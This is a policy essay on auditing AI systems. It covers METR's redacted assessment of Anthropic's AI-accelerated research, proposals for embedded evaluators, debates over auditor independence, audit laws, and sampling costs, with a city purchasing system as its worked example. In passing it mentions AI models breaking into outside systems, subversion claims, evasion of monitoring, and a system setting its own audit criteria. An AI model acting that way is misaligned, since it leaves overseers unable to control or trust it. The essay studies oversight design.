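The answer depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

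Readers cannot check the main conclusion, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. These included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research.

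Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, since the assessment concerned the danger of AI progress getting too fast. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit. As far as anyone has reported, no such body saw the unredacted report for this audit.

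Midway through METR's audit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-2 auditor should see records of how a company allocates computing power. An auditor whose client can cancel part of the audit has far less authority than AAL-3 requires.

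Even so, the access allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In August the public risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the factor was well below two.

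Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so the filing does not settle whether METR was right about the July models.

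### What a better arrangement would look like

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators first examine whether monitoring covers the important actions of a company's AI agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models stay aligned throughout their development. The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request.

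They want the work to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if the company still failed to act.

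Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the claims Apollo has proposed about subversion, including that no model ever attempted subversion while OpenAI was using it internally. This gives the audit a definite standard, so a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim.

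Confirming that a system never does something is much harder. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its models broke into outside systems. If evaluators read 30,000 transcripts chosen at random from a collection that size and found no break-in attempts, as many as 48,000 others could still contain one. They would need to search the whole collection automatically and plant examples to measure how often the search misses one.

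The two designs have different weaknesses. Evaluators who test only the developer's claims may miss a danger the developer did not mention, such as contractors' chats running without filters. A team with wide access but no specific claims to test can learn a lot about a company and still be unable to say whether it passed. A contract could provide for both by listing claims to check and reserving some of the evaluators' time for whatever they choose to investigate.

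### Are the evaluators independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is a poor check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges objects to this comparison in particular, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

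On independence, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as a form of money. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received through a programme at RAND, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

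Two days later, more than 100 researchers and others gave a partial answer in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that AI companies not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. They also want each company to have several evaluators, who are allowed to say publicly where they disagree. These conditions cover ownership and payment, but not friendships, indirect funding or the hope of a job.

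That last problem came up during the assessment at Anthropic. A member of METR's team had been discussing a job with the company and declined its offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits.

Outside auditors are short of staff. METR has about 35 employees, by the figure Gyges cites, and Anthropic has thousands. A small team can learn a lot from good samples without matching the company's headcount, and one person found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. But six people cannot follow every training run, every internal use of a model and every change in security, so they should state in their reports what they left out.

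A large firm would have enough people to do the audits but might not be independent. Accenture can supply far more people than METR, but in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude as part of a partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services. That partnership looks like the kind of other business that the open letter would rule out.

METR's only real power is to publish, and it has used that power to dispute Anthropic's preferred account, most clearly over the threshold. This is good evidence that its staff will contradict their host. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Gyges is therefore right that nobody should call it a regulator. This criticism would be much weaker if a law guaranteed the evaluators' access, or if someone other than the developer chose them.

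### Is there anything settled to audit?

Cotra objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This objection applies even to a perfectly independent auditor. An evaluator who concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer has no established rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's books, and another competent evaluator might disagree.

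Some narrower claims are easier to settle. An evaluator can determine whether monitoring covers every training run by comparing the list of runs with the list of monitored ones, and can test the monitor by trying to get a harmful action past it. METR and Redwood Research found, without needing to know the models' goals, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its more capable models.

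However, a company could pass many such checks and still be dangerous, because good monitoring does not show that a model is well aligned. An audit report should keep verified facts about controls separate from the evaluators' judgment of the overall risk. Cotra would prefer that evaluators investigate the main questions themselves, as METR did at Anthropic. Redactions matter even more in such investigations, because readers have no established method to rely on when they can't see the evidence.

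### What developers must do

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises about embedded evaluators are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

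Illinois is the only American state that requires an audit by law. Other state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents.

| Rule | Outside check | Other main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Hire an outside auditor | Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Publish a safety framework | 2027; audits from 2028 |
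| New York RAISE Act | None required | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | None required | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluations of models | Assess and reduce serious risks | August 2025; EU enforcement from August 2026 |

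The Illinois audit is narrow. According to Charnock and colleagues, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's requirements. The main requirement is to publish a framework that explains how the developer deals with catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors. An auditor can verify that a company follows its framework. But the company writes the framework, and if it promises outside tests only "where appropriate", almost any conduct will comply. The developer also picks the auditor, which worked badly when polluting plants in Gujarat picked theirs.

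In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for qualified independent evaluators to test their models. The code makes exceptions, for example when a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or when the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. This requirement covers evaluations of models, so a developer can meet it without letting anyone audit the company.

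### What deployers must do

The EU's AI Act also places duties on deployers that use AI for purposes it lists as high-risk, such as hiring. They must follow the developer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year may find half of the year's logs deleted.

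None of these duties includes an independent audit. The deployer writes its own assessment of how the system affects people's rights, and for most of the listed uses the developer certifies its own system. National authorities can demand the documents and investigate, but nobody has to check a deployer that attracts no attention. The Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules would also postpone these duties, which would not apply to the purchasing system anyway.

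New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divide each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The auditor doesn't have to examine age or disability, or find out whether the tool picks good employees.

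Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results for 18, about 5%, and notices to applicants for 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. An employer with bad results may also find it safer to publish nothing and risk a fine, which starts at no more than $500.

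New York City hardly looked for violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. This is probably in part because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. A public register of every hiring tool in use would let outsiders see which audits were missing.

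The EU's Digital Services Act has a much stronger audit duty, but it covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. Among other things, the auditor checks how the company assesses and reduces the risks its service creates, including risks from the algorithms that choose what people see. The company must give the auditor access to data and premises, and the auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will act on each recommendation or why it won't.

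These companies choose their own auditors. To limit the pressure this puts on auditors, the law bans fees that depend on the result and bars auditors from selling the company other services for a year before and after the audit. Companies published the first reports in late 2024. A single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to go through the findings duty by duty to judge how well a platform did.

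A regulator also backs up these audits, and a city's AI purchasing system has no such regulator. The European Commission can investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million in a case opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit.

A large platform is easier to audit in one respect. It usually builds the algorithms it runs, so it has the records of how engineers designed and trained the system as well as how the system affected users. A city that rents a model has only some of these records.

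### What the deployer's auditor cannot see

The evidence about the purchasing system is split between the public body, which knows what the system bought, and the developer, which knows what the model is and how it was developed.

| Question | What the public body holds | What only the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system follow the purchasing rules? | Orders, offers, instructions, permissions | Usually nothing further |
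| Which model made the decision? | The version name the vendor reported | What actually ran under that name, and any change to filters or settings on the vendor's servers |
| Why did it choose this supplier? | The saved input, and often only a summary of the reasoning | The full written reasoning, if the vendor kept it, and the model's internal activity |
| Could it have a hidden flaw? | Its behaviour in the body's own cases | Training records, weights, and internal test results, including unpublished ones |
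| Have other customers had this fault? | Rumours and news reports | Incident reports from every customer |

Suppose the share of orders going to one large supplier rises from 20% to 35% in March, although nobody at the public body changed anything. The auditor can confirm the rise from the orders, rule out a change in prices, and show by running saved cases that the system now favours the supplier. But if the old version is no longer available, the auditor can't show that the vendor caused the shift by changing the model. The developer could check this in minutes using its release records.

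A developer's auditor may not see how deployers set up their systems. METR could spend a year inside Anthropic without learning that a city had told its purchasing system to cut costs by 10% and never delay a delivery, or that an official had given the system the right to edit the supplier register. So a favourable audit of the model does not show that a particular system built on it is safe, and a vendor's certificate cannot replace an audit of the deployer.

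A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids some of these gaps. It knows which version is running, can keep old versions indefinitely, and can let its auditor inspect the weights. It still doesn't have the training records. It also takes over work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as watching for misuse and keeping the weights secure.

A body that rents its model has to obtain the missing evidence by contract. It could require notice before any change to the model, access to the old version for a year, the model's full reasoning for its auditor, and prompt warning of faults that other customers report. A similar arrangement exists in accounting for companies that outsource their payroll. The payroll firm's auditor writes one report on the firm's controls, and the auditors of all the firm's customers use it. The report comes with a list of controls that each customer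 must operate itself. If forty cities equally shared the cost of a $1 million AAL-2 audit of their common vendor, each would pay $25,000.

One city has little power to demand any of this from a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, though forty cities buying together would have more. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. The city's auditor could apply this to the change in March by reporting that the vendor would not say whether it had replaced the model and treating the system as untested since February.

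## How much auditing for how much power

A city that has access to its vendor's records still has to decide how much auditing to pay for. The standard economic answer is to keep adding checks as long as the next one should prevent more harm than it costs.

For the purchasing system, a reviewer who costs $120,000 a year and spends half an hour on each order costs about $30 a check. If the public body checks a random share s of its orders as they happen, a new fault produces, on average, 1/s bad orders before the auditor draws one, and the body loses $2,000 on each. With f new faults a year and 1.2 million orders, the yearly cost is

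$36 million × s + f × $2,000 / s

The left-hand term is the reviewers' pay and the right-hand term is the money lost before detection. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

s = √(f × 2,000 / 36,000,000)

With four new faults a year, the best share of orders to check is 1.5%, or about 1,500 a month. Sixteen new faults a year would justify only twice as many checks. Nobody knows the number of new faults in advance, but if a wrong guess leads to checking half or twice the best number of orders, the total cost rises by only 25%.

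The result also depends on which harms the body counts. If it ignores losses that fall on others, such as a small firm that the system wrongly passes over, it will buy too little auditing. The rule uses averages, so it is a poor guide where one decision could be ruinous.

### Which reports to verify

The cost rule treats all orders alike, but some reports deserve more suspicion than others. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) works out which reports to verify. In one reading of the model, an investor puts money into a firm whose earnings only the owner can see. The investor can learn the true figure only through a costly audit. The two agree beforehand on what the owner will pay and when an audit will take place.

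Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on earnings, because the owner would always report whatever figure led to the smallest payment. The owner therefore pays a fixed sum unless earnings are low, in which case the owner asks for an audit and pays less. Auditing only low earnings is best under the model's assumptions. This arrangement resembles an ordinary bond, which pays a set amount unless the firm goes bankrupt.

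Townsend then showed that auditing only some of the low reports, chosen at random, can be better still. Suppose an owner who earned $150 owes $100, but would owe only $40 after a bad year. An owner who reports honestly keeps $50. An owner who falsely reports a bad year keeps $110 if nobody audits the report, and nothing if an audit exposes the lie. An owner who cares only about the average outcome gains nothing by lying once the chance of an audit reaches 55%, so auditing every low report would waste money.

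The purchasing system also writes reports. Most record that the cheapest qualifying offer won, but some give a reason for an exception, for example that only one supplier could deliver in time. The auditor should check exceptions much more often, because they allow orders that the usual rule would not.

The auditor still can't ignore ordinary orders. In the model, a false report that goes unaudited costs the investor nothing, because the owner pays the fixed sum anyway, but a purchasing system that wrongly reports an ordinary order may have overpaid. The body could come closer to the model by fixing catalogue prices for common goods, so that a box of paper costs the same whatever the system reports. Townsend also assumes that the owner knows the truth and that audits never make mistakes, but an AI system may misread an offer and give no sign of it in its report.

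### How nuclear and bank regulators set the amount

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and adds inspections when a plant's performance falls. It grades problems by colour, with green for very low safety significance and white for the next level up.

| Condition of the plant | Inspection hours |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 1,250 a year, down from about 2,000 |
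| One white problem | 16 to 40 extra |
| Two white problems | 80 to 120 extra |
| Degraded performance | About 200 extra |
| Multiple or repeated serious problems | About 3,000 extra |

The normal level comes from a staff proposal, NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) gives the hours for white problems and exempts those the operator found itself, so operators have a reason to look for problems. An NRC procedure for degraded performance estimates 200 hours.

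The largest figure is the budget for one inspection under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022). Most of the inspection team has to come from headquarters or other regions, and the team must also examine whether the NRC itself responded properly as the plant's performance declined. When a plant's problems are serious, the NRC therefore increases the inspectors' independence as well as their hours.

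The normal level of auditing is a matter of judgement. NRC staff found that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, while inspection hours had fallen by only 7%. They accepted that they could not calculate exactly how many hours such trends justified. They still proposed a 38% cut, and listed among its drawbacks that inspectors might miss hidden faults and be slower to notice a decline.

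The agency made the cut partly because of safety data and partly because Congress and President Trump had told it to reduce the burden on operators. The commissioners approved the plan in March (NRC, 2026), with one further cut. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but it will take place every three years, according to NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

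Bank supervisors vary their effort mainly by a bank's size, because the failure of a large bank does far more damage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long stationed examiners full time in the largest ones and visited small ones periodically. In October 2025, it reorganized its supervisors into three groups (OCC, 2025). American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move* gives the boundaries as $30 billion and $500 billion in assets, with foreign-owned banks in the top group. For community banks, the OCC has since dropped examination requirements that no law or regulation imposes, according to OCC's *Examinations* (2025).

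More examination does not help if nobody acts on the findings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

An auditor of AI systems could combine the two approaches by setting the starting level of auditing according to how much damage a system can do, as with banks, and then adjusting it based on the system's performance, as with reactors.

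### Three grants of power

Han sorts AI systems into four levels by whether they assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. The top level, autonomous action, includes both a system that buys $1,000 of paper without approval and one that rewrites the purchasing rules, but the two need very different audits.

The table below uses the uneven version of the purchasing example, with 99,000 orders of $1,000 and 1,000 orders of $101,000 each month. The body has decided it must not overlook a loss of $200,000 a month. That limit is a judgement. The entries marked C follow from it and from the assumptions explained below, while those marked J are separate judgements.

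| | Recommends, and a person signs | Awards contracts up to $10,000, with reversible payments | Sets criteria, awards any contract, changes its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable undetected faults a month | Fewer than 200 small or 2 large bad orders that officials sign (C) | Fewer than 200 bad orders (C) | None among the largest contracts (C) |
| Sample | About 290 recommendations a month, if officials catch 90% of bad ones (C) | About 1,500 orders a month (C) | Every large order, and about 1,150 small ones a day if tools change daily (C) |
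| Frequency | Monthly (J) | About 50 orders a day (C), with results within four days (J) | Before each large award and after every change of tools (J) |
| Tests | 30 planted bad recommendations a month (C) | Simulated work before launch and after each model change (J) | The same, plus searches for hidden aims and attempts to break limits, after every change (J) |
| Access | Offers, recommendations and signed orders (J) | Also tamper-evident logs, full reasoning and the previous model version (J) | Also model internals, training records and continuous monitoring (J) |
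| Auditor | The body's internal auditor, with a yearly outside re-check (J) | A firm that the national audit office appoints, with a second firm re-checking 20% (J) | Several independently chosen teams (J) |

When officials sign every order, the auditor can test them by mixing 30 bad recommendations in with the real ones. If the officials catch all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of similar bad recommendations.

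If officials miss 10% of bad recommendations, the system would have to make about 2,000 bad small recommendations, or 20 bad large ones, for officials to sign enough to reach the $200,000 limit. Checking about 150 small and 140 large recommendations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one in either case. If officials catch only half of the bad recommendations, the required sample rises to about 1,270. If they catch none, it is about 2,250, the same as with no sign-off.

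When the system awards small contracts on its own, people still decide the 1,000 large ones. The auditor needs to check a sample of about 1,500 small orders a month, which costs about $530,000 a year. Having people approve all the small orders, at five minutes each, would cost nearly $6 million a year. By the cost rule, a sample of this size is worth the money if about eight new faults appear a year, and if fewer appear, the body is paying extra for certainty.

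Reversible payments help only if the auditor works quickly. Suppose the body holds each payment for 14 days, and reviewing an order and stopping payments takes four days. The auditor then has ten days to draw a bad order before any money leaves. Daily checks have a 63% chance of catching a fault in that time if it affects 200 orders a month, and a 99% chance if it is five times as common. If the auditor waited until the end of the month to draw the sample, the money for the first 16 days would already be gone.

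### When the grant has to shrink

A system that can award contracts of any size can exceed the $200,000 limit with a single order. If one of 1,000 orders is bad, an auditor would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of including it, and finding it after the supplier has vanished does little good. People therefore have to approve every large order before the system places it, which means the system no longer has the power to award large contracts alone.

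The system's power to change its own tools makes auditing the small orders impractical too. Han points out that rearranging the agents in a system can change what it does even if the model stays the same. If the tools change every day, each version places only about 3,300 small orders, and a fault at the tolerable rate affects about seven of them. The auditor would need to check about 1,150 orders a day to have a 95% chance of finding an affected order. That would take more than 100 reviewers, twice as many as it takes to approve every order by hand.

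The auditor could skip minor changes, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes to an AI system are big enough to require a new audit. If officials left that decision to the purchasing system, it would control when it was audited.

Even auditing every decision is not enough if the system writes the criteria it is audited against. If a purchasing system requires bidders to hold a certificate that only one firm has, every order to that firm will follow the rules. The auditor therefore needs a standard that the system did not write.

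More money would not make up for this in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues called audits at their top AI Assurance Level infeasible and those one level below very difficult at best. They added that a very sceptical party would not rely on audits at the lower of these two levels when the stakes were very high.

The body should therefore reduce the powers it grants until an available audit can cover them. The system can propose criteria for officials to adopt, recommend large contracts for officials to approve, and request new tools that officials install once a month after testing. Because the tools then change monthly, the 1,500 checks cover each version.

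Officials should take back a power from an AI system if auditing its use costs more than the labour it saves, or if a single undetected act could do more damage than their organisation can accept.

### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that much auditing is a ritual that produces comfort. Audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities since the 1980s. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether an organisation had systems for controlling it. Organisations then reshaped their work to produce records that auditors could check. Few people asked whether this improved the service, and when an audit failed, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

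AI audits could easily become a formality too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that they might devolve into a "checkbox exercise". If an official signs 100,000 recommendations a month without reading them, the file contains a signature for every order, but the official has reviewed none of them.

The best protection is to measure what each check finds. NRC staff did this for inspections of how well nuclear plants find and fix their own problems. Those inspections produced 972 findings in ten years. Only 12 were rated white, one step above the lowest level of significance, and none of the 12 came from the team inspection held every two years. The staff proposed dropping the team inspection, but the commissioners kept it, with two fewer inspectors and only every three years, according to the NRC's instructions to its staff. The count gave the staff and commissioners evidence to debate, but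 it doesn't settle who was right, because an inspection that finds nothing serious may still deter carelessness.

The purchasing auditor can get better evidence by publishing how many planted bad orders the reviewers catch. The body should stop paying for any check whose results could not change what officials do.

This does not fully answer Power's objection. Auditors are most likely to rely on paperwork when they cannot test the work itself, such as when a system sets its own criteria. An audit could then do harm by reassuring people about a power that officials should have taken back.

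### Small deployers

Auditing has fixed costs, so it burdens small organisations most. Few towns could afford even the lightest developer audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which costs $300,000 or more. Checking a sample of orders doesn't get cheaper in proportion to a town's size either.

Suppose a town places 1,000 orders a month, averaging $2,000 each, and ten of them are bad. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad order, an auditor must check about 260 a month, which costs about $93,000 a year. One employee could approve all 1,000 orders in half of each working month, for about $60,000 a year. So the objection is right that auditing can make delegation too expensive for a small deployer. But this town would lose little by keeping a person in charge, since the system could still prepare the orders.

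Towns can also share an audit. If forty towns of this size use the same system with the same settings, an auditor can treat their 40,000 orders as one group. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 40 bad orders, the auditor must check about 2,900, or 72 per town, which costs each town about $26,000 a year. This works well for finding faults in the shared system but much less well for finding one town's own mistakes. If ten of a single town's orders were bad, 72 checks there would find at least one only about half the time.

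The OCC's lighter treatment of community banks is a precedent for asking less of small deployers, but a deployer's size is a less reliable guide to risk than a bank's. A model that makes the same error in a thousand small towns can do as much damage as one that makes it in a large country's government. How much the model itself is audited should therefore depend on the total power its users have given it.

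### Whether a good record should earn lighter checks

Regulators often reward a good record with less oversight. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes the 2026 oversight cuts to 25 years of safe operation and says plants that keep performing well will face a lower burden. This saves money, gives operators a reason to behave well, and lets inspectors spend more time on plants with problems.

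A record can be misleading, though. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC later estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Yet in April 2002 the agency rated Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country for the previous year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry.

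A good record also depends on how thoroughly someone has checked. Minor findings at US nuclear plants were lowest in 2020, which NRC staff attribute to the pandemic's effect on inspections. Under the rules approved in 2026, inspectors will also document fewer minor problems, so the plants' records will look better even if the plants don't improve. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading security drills at the plants by 2028 and will instead watch operators run them. If an operator earns lighter checks and then runs more of them itself, its later record is weaker evidence.

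A vendor can replace an AI model overnight, a problem that reactors mostly lack. A year of the small-contract audit gives 18,000 checks, and if all are clean, the fault rate is probably below 0.02%. But that result applies only to the model that was checked. A month after an update, the auditor has 1,500 checks of the new model, and if all are clean, its fault rate is probably below 0.2%.

The old model's record keeps some value if the auditor can still run that model. The auditor can give the old and new versions last month's saved orders and compare their choices. Where the versions agree, the evidence about the old version's choices still applies to the new one.

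In Han's small test on financial cases, later releases of a model agreed with the first about 91% of the time. At that rate, the two versions would disagree on about 8,900 of the 99,000 small orders. If the auditor checks 300 of these at random and finds all the new choices sound, probably fewer than 1% of the new choices in the disagreements are faulty, which is less than 0.1% of all orders. This comparison covers only orders like last month's, so the auditor still has to test how the new model responds to new situations, such as a new kind of hidden instruction on a supplier's website.

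Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state which model version and settings they cover, and that lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. This is the right way to treat the system's record, but the public body's own record still counts after an update. If its officials have answered alarms quickly, kept complete logs and reported their own mistakes for three years, a new model gives little reason to doubt them. The auditor can reasonably spend less time interviewing those officials and testing their procedures, as long as the same people are still in charge.

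The system's own good record can justify a smaller concession. After a year without a serious fault, the auditor might halve the monthly sample from 1,500 orders to 750. The chance of catching a fault that affects 200 orders a month would fall from 95% to 78%, and the average loss before detection would rise from $66,000 to $132,000. The body would save about $265,000 a year in reviewers' pay, so by the cost rule the smaller sample is worthwhile if the body expects no more than about four new faults a year. The auditor should return to 1,500 orders as soon as the vendor changes the model.
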